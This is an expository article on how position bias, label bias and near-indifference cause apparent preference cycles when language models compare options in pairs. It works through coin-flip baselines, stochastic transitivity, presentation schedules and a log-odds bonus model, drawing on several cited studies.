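# How order bias and near-indifference produce preference cycles in language models

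## Preference cycles, position bias and near-indifference

A preference cycle is a set of choices that favors A over B, B over C, and C over A. Psychologists and economists have long looked for such cycles in people, and researchers now look for them in large language models. The usual method is paired comparison, in which a researcher gives the model two options at a time from a list, records each pick, and checks whether the picks fit together into a ranking. If they don't, the reason may be that the model hardly distinguishes between the options and picks based on the order in which the question lists them, rather than that its values are incoherent.

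A model that has no view about which of three acts is worst can still produce a preference cycle if it always picks the act listed first. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five language models vignettes that included a boy throwing rocks at grazing cows, another boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a woman spraying graffiti on the steps of a courthouse. Human raters scored each of these acts 3.3 on a five-point scale of wrongness. Suppose a researcher asks a model with this habit to compare the acts in pairs, listing the rocks before the insult, the insult before the graffiti, and the graffiti before the rocks. Its answers would make the rocks worse than the insult, the insult worse than the graffiti, and the graffiti worse than the rocks. If the last question had listed the rocks first, the answers would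 have formed a consistent ranking, but that ranking would also have reflected only the order in which the acts were listed.

Transitivity rules out preference cycles. It requires that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. No ranking can represent a cycle, because whichever option is ranked first, another is preferred to it. The money-pump argument, which Wasson and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Someone who has C and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, ending up with C again and three cents less. Some decision theorists disagree that such preferences are irrational and have built theories that allow genuine cycles.

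### Ties, majorities and two kinds of bias

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so researchers often repeat it. The pairwise majority is the option the model chooses more often across repeated choices between the same two options. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) uses the same notion for human judges. An even split is a tie. In a strict cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a majority. In a tie-type violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This also breaks transitivity, but it can happen simply because small differences go unnoticed. The textbook example is a person who is indifferent between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, and between 8 and 9, but prefers 9 grams to 7.

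Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the question, while label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its tag, such as "A" or "1". The two are easy to confuse because the first option usually has the first label, so swapping the options changes both the position and the label of each. To separate the two biases, a researcher has to vary the labels independently of the order.

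Both biases matter most when the model values the options almost equally. Suppose a model rates the rocks at 3.3 and the insult at 3.1, and adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. With the rocks first, the model picks the rocks, by 3.8 to 3.1. With the insult first, it picks the insult, by 3.6 to 3.3. The value gap, meaning the difference between how much the model values two options apart from position and label, is only 0.2. Near-indifference is a value gap smaller than the boost from position or label. If the model instead compared the rocks with a murder rated at 5.0, the gap would be 1.7 and the order would make no difference. Near-indifference depends on the bias as well as the options, so a heavily biased model can be nearly indifferent between two acts that a less biased model clearly distinguishes.

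The link between closeness and cycles goes back at least to Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), who called a cyclic triple a "circular triad" in *On the method of paired comparisons*. Iida (2009), in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, lists the explanations they offered: the items may differ by less than the judge can distinguish, the quality being judged may not vary along a single dimension, or several such effects may operate at once. A judge who cannot tell two items apart but has to pick one may choose by position.

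Maas and colleagues propose repetition as a filter. They treat a choice as stable if the judge makes it every time, and they argue that a cycle of stable choices is more likely to be genuine than a cycle of unstable ones. This is sensible for a person who errs at random, but it fails for a model with position bias because the model's error is not random. The model picks the first option however often the researcher repeats the question in the same order, so the cycle of rocks, insult and graffiti would pass the filter.

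The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking about every pair equally often in both orders and pooling the answers. This also gives the flip rate, the share of pairs whose chosen option changes when the order is swapped. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models, all of them old by now, to compare the answer options of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions in both orders. Their scores imply flip rates from about 17% for Qwen-1.5-110B to about 33% for GPT-4o, where random answers would give about 50%. Near-indifference may explain part of these rates. Each question has one right answer among four options, so half of its six pairs consist of two wrong answers, and a model may well be nearly indifferent between those. A flip rate therefore doesn't measure the strength of the bias alone, because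 the same bias flips more answers when the model's preference between the options is weak.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the letter labels with Arabic or Roman numerals, and the models' rankings stayed roughly 90% similar. This suggests that label style mattered little. The test can't show whether a model favours "A" over "B", because the first option still carried the first label.

### The coin-flip baseline

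If a model had no preferences and a fair coin settled each pair, 25% of triples would be cycles, so this is the baseline for judging whether a cycle rate is high. Three options make three pairs, which gives eight equally likely outcomes. In six of them, as Maas and colleagues set out, one option wins twice, another wins once and the last never wins, which makes a ranking. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, in which every option wins once. Biologists use the same baseline for animals. Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, took six in eight as the chance level for a ranking when they tested how female fish chose among three males.

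Asking each question an odd number of times and taking the majority answer does not lower the 25% baseline, because the majority of an odd number of fair coin flips is itself a fair flip. A model that always picks the first option has the same baseline if a coin flip decides, once for each pair, which option comes first.

For n options the number of triples is C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Each has a one-in-four chance of being a cycle, so the expected number of cyclic triples is C(n,3)/4. The variance is 3C(n,3)/16, the same as if the triples were independent, even though they overlap. Two triples can share at most one pair, and knowing which option wins that pair doesn't change the chance that either triple is a cycle. If A beats B, a cycle still needs B to beat C and C to beat A, which has a chance of one in four. The covariances are therefore zero and the variances add up. *Transitivity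 in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) credits Kendall and Babington Smith with formulas for the first four moments of this count, and gives a variance of n³/32 for large n, which agrees with the expression above.

There are n! rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of results, so the chance that all the majorities form a ranking is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). These formulas give the following values.

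| Options | Triples | Expected cyclic triples | Standard deviation | Chance of a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.37 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 2.56 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 120 | 30 | 4.74 | 0.00001% |

With few options, the absence of cycles is poor evidence of a real ranking. Iida reproduces the thresholds for a formal test. With three, four or five options, even a complete lack of cycles can't rule out coin flips at the 5% level. With seven options, three or fewer cyclic triples would rule them out.

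With many options, a cyclic share can look low even when it is near the maximum possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of cyclic triples among n options as n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. Among seven options, at most 14 of the 35 triples, or 40%, can be cyclic, and this maximum share falls towards 25% as n grows. A cyclic share of 25% among a hundred options is therefore close to the most disorder possible. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency corrects for the maximum by subtracting the ratio of the observed count to the maximum from 1. Choosing by coin flip gives an average coefficient of 0.375 with seven options and close to 0 with hundreds, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable either.

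Pokharel and colleagues analyse a noisy judge comparing n options spaced equally on a scale, where the chance of picking the lower option falls exponentially with the distance between the two. Cycles then arise almost entirely among close neighbours. Their expected number grows only in proportion to n, while the number of triples grows with n³, so the share of triples that are cyclic shrinks towards zero. When three small language models compared homeless households and emergency patients, however, this share stayed roughly constant as the number of cases rose.

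This is weaker evidence against the close-neighbour account than it seems. The researchers varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one pool, and for any judge, a random subset has on average the same cyclic share as the whole pool.

### Transitivity when choices vary

Plain transitivity suits a judge who always gives the same answer. For a judge who picks A over B 60% of the time, theorists state the condition in probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A,C) is also at least 0.5, where P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, note that this condition holds exactly when one can give every option a number such that the option chosen more often in any pair has the higher number and options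 that tie have equal numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C satisfy the condition.

These probabilities do not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities, here 0.7. The reasoning is that A and C are further apart than either neighbouring pair, so the choice between them should be the most lopsided. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies this condition to roundworms choosing between odours. Violating only the strong condition does not create a cycle, because a single ranking still matches the majority choice in every pair.

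A tie-type violation counts as a failure of weak stochastic transitivity, just as a strict cycle does. If A ties with B and B ties with C, at 0.5 each, and A beats C at 0.6, the condition holds from A to C but fails from C to A. C wins at least half the time against B, and B wins at least half the time against A, so C should win at least half the time against A, but it wins only 40% of the time.

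An experimenter who asks each question only a few times gets a rough estimate of the true probabilities. Suppose a model prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7, and A to C with probability 0.55. These preferences are transitive, but if each pair is asked five times, the three majorities form a cycle about 26% of the time, slightly more often than if every answer were a coin flip. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that claiming an individual violates transitivity requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence of this kind was lacking for people. With language models, researchers can often remove the sampling error by reading the probability that the model assigns to each answer, as Song and colleagues do, instead of counting repeated picks. This doesn't remove position bias, because the bias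 is part of that probability.

A random utility model instead explains varying choices by assuming that each choice follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each come up a third of the time. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so each of these preferences has a probability of two thirds. Together they form a strict cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though every single choice follows a transitive ranking and the random utility model holds.

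Song and colleagues point out that neither condition implies the other, so the reverse also happens. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C 60% of the time. These preferences satisfy the weak condition, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

Under a random utility model, P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) must lie between 1 and 2, because any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* reports that, for up to five options, choices fit a random utility model exactly when every triple stays within these bounds. The three equally likely rankings give a sum of 2, the upper limit. A cycle in which every majority exceeds two thirds has a sum above 2, so it cannot come from a mixture of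 rankings. The model that always picked the first act has a sum of 3 when the rocks, the insult and the graffiti each lead one question, so it violates random utility. When the same questions are counterbalanced, each probability becomes 0.5 and the sum becomes 1.5, so the model's choices satisfy the weak condition, the strong condition and random utility.

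## Paint colours and résumés: choices decided by position

Some language models choose almost entirely by position when two options are close in value. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) showed this in *Fragile Preferences* by asking models which of two paint colours is better for a child's room and which of two job applicants has the stronger résumé. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models that are now old. For each model, they sorted the options into four tiers of quality. GPT-4o-mini's colour tiers were "Ideal" (such as Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue), "Fair", "Plain" and "Harsh" (such as Onyx and Obsidian). The résumés, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for four professions, ranged from "Best" to "Weak".

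The models then compared two options from the same tier, in both orders. Each colour question ran 50 times per order at each of several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At 0 the model almost always gives its most likely answer, while at 1 it gives each answer in proportion to its probability. At temperature 0, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier. The question named the two colours in an ordinary sentence and didn't label them with letters or numbers, so a preference for certain labels can't explain the result.

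The researchers' choice of pairs all but guarantees the 98% figure, so the figure doesn't show how often position decides choices in general. They picked pairs in which the models chose neither colour consistently. A model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so if it doesn't choose the same colour in both orders, it must choose the same position. The selection doesn't determine which position that is. Yin and colleagues found that the models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor.

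The pattern also holds at temperature 1, as the share of choices that went to the first option shows:

| Model | Ideal colours | Fair | Plain | Harsh | Best résumés | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

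Each colour figure comes from a single pair, so any of them could reflect something peculiar to those two colours. But the same shift appears in the résumé results and in Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer model. From the best tier to the worst, Claude 4 Sonnet chose the first colour 91%, 16%, 4% and 2% of the time.

When choosing among three poorer options, models sometimes favoured the middle one. GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 always chose the middle colour in the Plain tier. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare options with a typical example learned in training, which makes good options seem better and poor ones worse, but they admit that this doesn't explain a preference for the middle.

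### Looking for a preference behind the bias

A model that always picks the first option may have no preference, or one too weak to overcome its order bias. Yin and colleagues separate the two cases by raising the temperature. In their illustration, a model values A at 5 and B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 the first option wins in both orders, so the pooled result is an even split, as if the model had no preference.

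Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value imitates a higher temperature. When listed first, A now wins 62.5% of the time and B wins 87.5%. With the two orders pooled, B wins 62.5% of the time. More generally, if the value gap is g and the random amount is spread evenly between −w and w, the better option's pooled share is 1/2 + g/(2w), provided that the gap and the position boost together don't exceed w. The boost doesn't affect this share because it helps each option equally often.

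The researchers collected 600 answers per pair at temperature 1. The models showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs. Most of the colour preferences were slight. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow 56% of the time. In the most lopsided colour pair, Llama 3 8B chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time.

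The count of eight is uncertain because it depends on the statistical test. The published p-values for the colours match one-sided tests, and doubling them to make them two-sided leaves seven pairs below the usual 5% threshold. A strict correction for running twelve tests leaves three. However, the test treats all 600 answers as flips of a single coin, but position makes the answers within each order more predictable than that. A test that allowed for this would be more sensitive and might find more preferences. The three strongest results are convincing with or without these changes.

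Those preferences may not reflect what suits a children's room, because the model answers with the name of a colour and may lean towards a name for unrelated reasons. Names did sway Claude 3 Haiku in the résumé experiment, where it picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. Yin and colleagues conclude that order can lead a model to choose an inferior option, but for the colours "inferior" means only that the same model chooses it less often at temperature 1.

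Preferences fall into three classes. A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and still picks it more often at temperature 1. It is fragile if position determines the choice at temperature 0 but the model picks one option more often at temperature 1. The model is indifferent if position determines its choice at temperature 0 and it picks each option equally often at temperature 1. Fragile and indifferent pairs both count as near-indifference.

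Whether a pair counts as fragile or indifferent depends partly on how many answers the researcher collects. With 600 answers, a share must reach about 54% for an ordinary two-sided test to rule out an even split. With 6,000, about 51.3% is enough, so some pairs that look indifferent now would probably turn out to be fragile.

More data won't help if the bias is so strong that randomness never overturns it. In the illustration, a position boost of 0.6 would make the first option win every time, and the pooled split would be exactly even although the model still values B more. Something similar may have happened with the résumés in the two lowest tiers, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the second résumé 99% to 100% of the time, even at temperature 1, and its pooled choices split evenly. That result could reflect either indifference or a preference hidden by the bias.

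A researcher who can read the model's answer probabilities can estimate its preference better by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of A over B when A is first and subtracts the same amount when A is second. Under this assumption, averaging the log-odds from the two orders leaves only the preference. Suppose A wins with probability 0.99 when it is first, and B wins with probability 0.998 when it is first. B's pooled share is 50.4%, which looks like indifference, but the averaged log-odds imply that the model would choose B about 69% of the time without the bias.

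### Size and direction in newer models

Zhang and colleagues also measured the bias in three models that judged pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature 0, with ties allowed. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 87% of these, and whichever came first both times in only one case. Order seldom affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict. In the 142 cases where it did, the model chose the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38, a small lean towards the second. The rest followed neither pattern.

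The biases that Zhang and colleagues fitted to these data imply that, across many pairs of equally good summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second summary about 110 times as often as the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would choose the second about 1.25 times as often.

A single model can also favour the first option on one task and the second on another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in 83% of its 329 order-affected cases. But in Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it compared answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of them. The newer GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17, which could easily be chance. Both models gave the answers more than 9 out of 10 on average when they saw them one at a time. Yin and colleagues' pattern would therefore predict a preference for the first answer, although the two judging tasks differ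 in other ways that might explain the reversal.

Larger comparisons show wide differences between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures the gap between the first option's share of wins and 50% in 21 models. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models were generally less biased than small ones.

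However, an overall average like this can miss a bias that changes direction. GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 chose the first colour almost every time in the top two tiers and the second almost every time in the bottom two. Its average rate of choosing the first colour across all four tiers would be close to 50%, even though position decided nearly every choice.

A more informative measure is how often a model picks the same position after the order changes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judge models, the judges chose whichever response appeared first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever appeared second in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict in only 64.8%.

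More recent models also show order effects on a related task, sorting texts into ordered categories. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the categories in the prompt changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of each model's answers, with GPT-5.4 changing the fewest. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling doesn't account for these changes.

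### Separating labels from position

Many of these judging experiments give the first option the label "A", so their results may mix position bias with label bias. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied position and label independently. They showed a 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first or, in other versions, farther from it. They swapped the two candidate sets and also their labels, so that "B" came before "C" in half the prompts and after it in the other half. They drew the sets at random from the same list, so the two candidates probably often differed little in how close they were to the first set.

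When the sets were labelled with letters, GPT-4 chose "B" over "C" 74% of the time but chose the first candidate only 54% of the time, so its label bias was much stronger than its position bias. When Brucks and Toubia replaced the letters with symbols, the label bias nearly vanished, and GPT-4 chose one symbol over the other 54% of the time. But its position bias grew, and it chose the first candidate 73% of the time. In the most natural version of the question, which listed the sets as A, B and C and asked which was closer, both biases favoured B, and GPT-4 chose it 92% of the time.

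Other models show a different balance between the two biases. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked older models which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. Swapping only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" changed 10% of Mistral 7B's answers, about as many as a trivial punctuation change did. Swapping the scenarios while keeping the labels in order changed 78%, so position affected its answers far more than the label did.

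Llama 3.1 70B showed the reverse. Swapping the labels changed 37% of its answers, but swapping the scenarios changed only 19%. This is probably because its position and label biases pull in opposite directions. Swapping the scenarios while the labels stay fixed gives each scenario a new position and a new label, so the two effects would partly cancel.

Neutral labels are only a partial remedy. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time, and that neutral labels cut this by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Position seems to dominate in very long lists. Most models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) favoured the early part of a list of 160 options, and a similar preference for early positions persisted in the control experiment when the researchers reversed the numbering.

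Telling the model about the problem doesn't solve it either. When Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels, it still chose the first option 64% of the time. They did solve it by asking each question in every combination of order, label and wording and taking the majority answer. Each of the two candidate sets then won half the time.

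## Three options, each pair asked once: when position bias produces a cycle

In the rule Yin and colleagues use to illustrate a choice between two options, the first option gets a bonus b on top of its value, and the language model picks the option with the higher total. The same rule can also show how many cycles position bias produces among three options.

Suppose a language model values A at 5.25, B at 5.10 and C at 5.00, and adds a bonus of 0.20 to whichever option is shown first. A researcher asks about each pair once, showing B before A and C before B. B beats A by 5.30 to 5.25, and C beats B by 5.20 to 5.10. A beats C in either order, because the bonus lifts C only to 5.20. The answers form a strict cycle, although the values rank the options clearly and nothing in the answers is random. If the researcher had shown A before B, A would have beaten both other options and there would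 have been no cycle.

### Which options can form a cycle

In the bonus model, three options can form a cycle only if both neighbouring value gaps, best to middle and middle to worst, are smaller than b. The outer gap, best to worst, is the sum of the two.

To see why, call the options A, B and C from best to worst and leave aside exact ties. A worse option can beat a better one only if it comes first and the gap between them is smaller than b. There are two possible cycles:

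- B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Two worse options have won, B against A and C against B, so both neighbouring gaps are smaller than b.
- A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. C has beaten A, so the outer gap is smaller than b. Each neighbouring gap is smaller still.

A cycle can therefore occur even when there is a clear preference between the best and the worst option, as in the example, where the gap of 0.25 between them is larger than the bonus. A cycle can't occur if one option's rating differs from both of the others by more than the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, the thrown rocks (3.3) and the insult (3.1) can't form a cycle with a murder rated at 5.0, whatever the order of the questions. If a study found such a cycle, a position bonus of that size couldn't explain it.

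The rule simplifies by treating closeness as a sharp threshold, but order does matter most where preferences are weak. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) found that swapping the order changed 36.6% of the answers a model was least certain about and none of those it was most certain about.

### Three presentation schedules

Even when all the gaps are small enough, a cycle also depends on the presentation schedule, the rule that decides which option of each pair comes first. Three schedules cover the main possibilities:

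- **Random orders:** a coin flip decides the order of each pair separately.
- **List order:** the researcher writes the options in one random list and always shows the earlier one first.
- **Rotating order:** A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, or the reverse. The researcher picks one of these two directions at random.

If all three gaps are smaller than b, the option shown first in each pair always wins. With random orders, the answers are then equivalent to three coin flips, which gives the 25% baseline. A list order never produces a cycle because the answers reproduce the list, while a rotating order always produces one.

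If only the gap between A and C is larger than b, A beats C in either order, and a cycle requires B to come before A and C to come before B. If a separate coin flip sets the order of each pair, this happens a quarter of the time. If every pair follows the order of a single list, it happens only with C, B, A, one of the six possible lists. If the pairs follow a rotation, so that each option comes first once, it happens in one of the two directions.

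| Value gaps | Random orders | List order | Rotating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three below b | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Only the outer gap above b | 25% | 16.7% | 50% |
| A neighbouring gap above b | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random orders are a mixture of the other two schedules. Three pairs have eight possible combinations of orders, of which six match a list and two match a rotation. The cycle rate for random orders is therefore always three quarters of the list rate plus one quarter of the rotation rate.

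A rotating order produces cycles because it is balanced, with every option coming first once and second once. When the option listed first always wins, every option gets the same number of wins, which no ranking can produce. The same holds for larger odd numbers of options. If seven options are so close in value that the one listed first always wins, and each comes first in three of its six comparisons, each wins three. This produces 14 cyclic triples out of 35, the maximum possible.

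### Cycle rates when values are spread evenly

In a real set of options, some gaps are smaller than the bonus and others are larger. Suppose the three values are drawn independently and uniformly from a scale of 0 to 1. The bonus b is then a fraction of the scale, and one can calculate the cycle rates exactly.

The chance that a particular neighbouring gap is at least b is (1 − b)³. Removing a stretch of length b from that gap leaves three values on a scale of length 1 − b, and (1 − b)³ is the chance that three random values fit on such a scale. By the same reasoning, both neighbouring gaps are at least b with probability (1 − 2b)³, or zero once b exceeds one half. Call the chance that both are below b N. Then:

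N = 1 − 2(1 − b)³ + max(0, 1 − 2b)³

Call the chance that the outer gap is below b R. Any of the three values can be the lowest, and the other two must lie less than b above it. This gives 3(1 − b)b² when the lowest value is more than b from the top of the scale, plus b³ when it is closer:

R = 3b² − 2b³

The probability that only the outer gap exceeds b is N − R. Combining these probabilities with the rates in the table above gives a cycle rate of N/4 for random orders, (N − R)/6 for a list order and R + (N − R)/2 for a rotating order. The flip rate is the probability that two values lie within b of each other, which is 1 − (1 − b)².

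| Bonus b | Flip rate | Random orders | List order | Rotating order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1.35% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 14.8% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 9.45% | 2.7% | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 18.75% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

These rates are calculated, not measured in any language model. The schedule can matter as much as the bias. With the same values and the same bias (a bonus of 0.2), a rotating order produces about ten times as many cycles as a list order.

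Under a list order, a strong bias can produce few cycles. The cycle rate peaks at one in 24 when b is 0.5, then falls to zero at b = 1, where order decides every answer.

The same averages apply to every triple in a larger set. Ten options make 120 triples, so a bonus of 0.2 would produce about 5.8 cycles on average with random orders and about 1.8 with a list order.

### Predicting cycles from the flip rate

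Researchers can't observe b directly, but they can measure the flip rate, f. For evenly spread values and random orders, the cycle rate is close to three eighths of f². When b is at most one half, the exact rate is lower than this by only three eighths of b⁴. Halving the flip rate therefore cuts the number of cycles to about a quarter.

*FiRE* (2026) reports that language models comparing English-to-Chinese translations for faithfulness gave the same verdict in both orders 65.6% of the time on average, a flip rate of about 34%. If position bias caused all of these flips, b would be about 0.19, and the expected cycle rates would be 4.4% for random orders, 1.3% for a list order and 13.5% for a rotating order.

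Real values may not be evenly spread, but two bounds on the cycle rate still hold when the orders are random. If the values are independent draws from any one distribution, the rate is at least f²/4. This is because the chance that one option lies within b of both others is at least f². Both neighbouring gaps are then below b, so a quarter of these triples form cycles. The rate is also at most 3f/8. A triple can form a cycle only if the answers to at least two of its pairs depend on order, so at most 3f/2 of all triples can form one, and a quarter of those do. For the translation verdicts, the bounds are 3.0% and 12.9%.

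The upper bound can show that position bias is too weak to explain a published cycle rate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples from a dataset of chatbot answers. The researchers varied the order to reduce position bias. If they chose each order at random and each sample held one triple, position bias alone could produce that rate only with a flip rate of at least 29%. With evenly spread values, the flip rate would have to be about 55%.

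That comparison is rough. A sample with more than three answers has more than one chance to be intransitive, and ties may have added to the count, because it includes every case in which A failed to beat C. But varying the order wouldn't have prevented cycles, because although it stops position bias from favouring any particular option on average, it produces more cycles than a fixed list would.

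### When the bias changes direction

In the bonus model, the same position always benefits. The language models in Yin and colleagues' study instead favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. This doesn't change the cycle rates for random orders, as long as the bonus stays the same size, because a coin flip still decides every close pair.

Even when every pair is shown in list order, position bias can produce a cycle if the favoured position changes between pairs. Suppose a researcher lists X, Y and Z in that order, with values of 5.05, 4.90 and 5.04. A bonus of 0.2 goes to the first option if the pair's average value is above 5 and to the second if it is below. Y beats X by 5.10 to 5.05, Z beats Y by 5.24 to 4.90, and X beats Z by 5.25 to 5.04, which completes a cycle. All three gaps are below 0.2, but a constant bonus would not have produced a cycle. The neighbouring-gap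 rule still holds, because a worse option can win only if the gap is smaller than the bonus.

### Adding random noise

A more realistic version of the model replaces the fixed outcome with a probability and, as Zhang and colleagues do, lets position shift the log-odds. The log-odds of choosing i over j are the value of i minus the value of j, plus b if i comes first or minus b if it comes second. The values and the bonus b are now both in units of log-odds. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so if b = 1, the first of two equally good options is chosen 73% of the time.

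*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Statisticians also use it for sport, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) compares the order effect to home advantage.

How much the noise matters depends on the language model. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked which of two European political parties was more right-wing, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so the version without noise describes that model fairly well. Only 16% of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities were that extreme.

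A bonus of 1 is realistic. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted such a position term to fifteen language models that compared answers to factual questions. In nine of them, the term was between 0.8 and 2.4 in size. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the first answer by 1.36, and DeepSeek-chat favoured the second by 2.40.

Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries in Zhang and colleagues' test but showed almost no position bias in this one (0.05). A position bonus measured on one task is therefore a poor predictor of cycles on another.

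### A fixed order can produce cycles even with unlimited data

Without an order term, this model can't produce a cycle of majorities, because its choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (*Models for Paired Comparison Data*, 2012). Position bias removes that guarantee, even if the researcher keeps the order the same throughout.

Suppose a researcher lists three options as 1, 2 and 3 and always shows the earlier one first. Their values are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and b = 1:

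| Question | Log-odds for the first option | Chance that the first option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2? | 0 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 0.599 |
| 2 or 3? | 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4 | 0.599 |
| 1 or 3? | 0 − 1.2 + 1 = −0.2 | 0.450 |

Option 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by a majority. These majorities come from the true probabilities, so asking each question a million times would only confirm the cycle. An option wins the majority exactly when its value plus any bonus is higher, so the majorities match the model without noise. The neighbouring-gap rule explains the cycle, since the list runs from worst to best, both neighbouring gaps are 0.6, and the outer gap is 1.2.

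If the researcher asked each question only once, these probabilities would produce a cycle about 27% of the time. Without position bias, noise alone would produce one about 19% of the time. Repeating the questions in the same order would move the rate towards 100% with the bias and towards zero without it.

The cycle comes from position bias, as the sum of the log-odds around the triple shows. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) proves that pairwise preferences fit a single set of scores only if the log-odds of i over j, j over k and k over i add up to zero for every triple. Here they add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0, which is b. The values of the options cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the three position terms. Each of these is b or −b, so they can't add up to zero. Their sum is b or −b under a list order, and 3b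 or −3b under a rotating order.

This leftover sum lets a researcher estimate the bias without asking about each pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues point out that asking about a pair in only one order confounds preference with position bias. Cai and colleagues show that a closed loop of comparisons can separate the two if its position terms don't cancel, and those of a triple never do. In the example, the sum gives b = 1, and subtracting 1 from the log-odds of each of the first two questions gives their value gaps, both 0.6.

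But this works only if the language model has no cyclic preferences of its own. A real cycle would also make the sum non-zero, and we can't tell from a single triple whether the cause is a real cycle or position bias. With more options, we can separate them, because if every pair is presented in list order, a constant position bonus adds the same amount, in the direction of the list, to the sum of every triple. There is no reason to expect the same pattern from real cycles.

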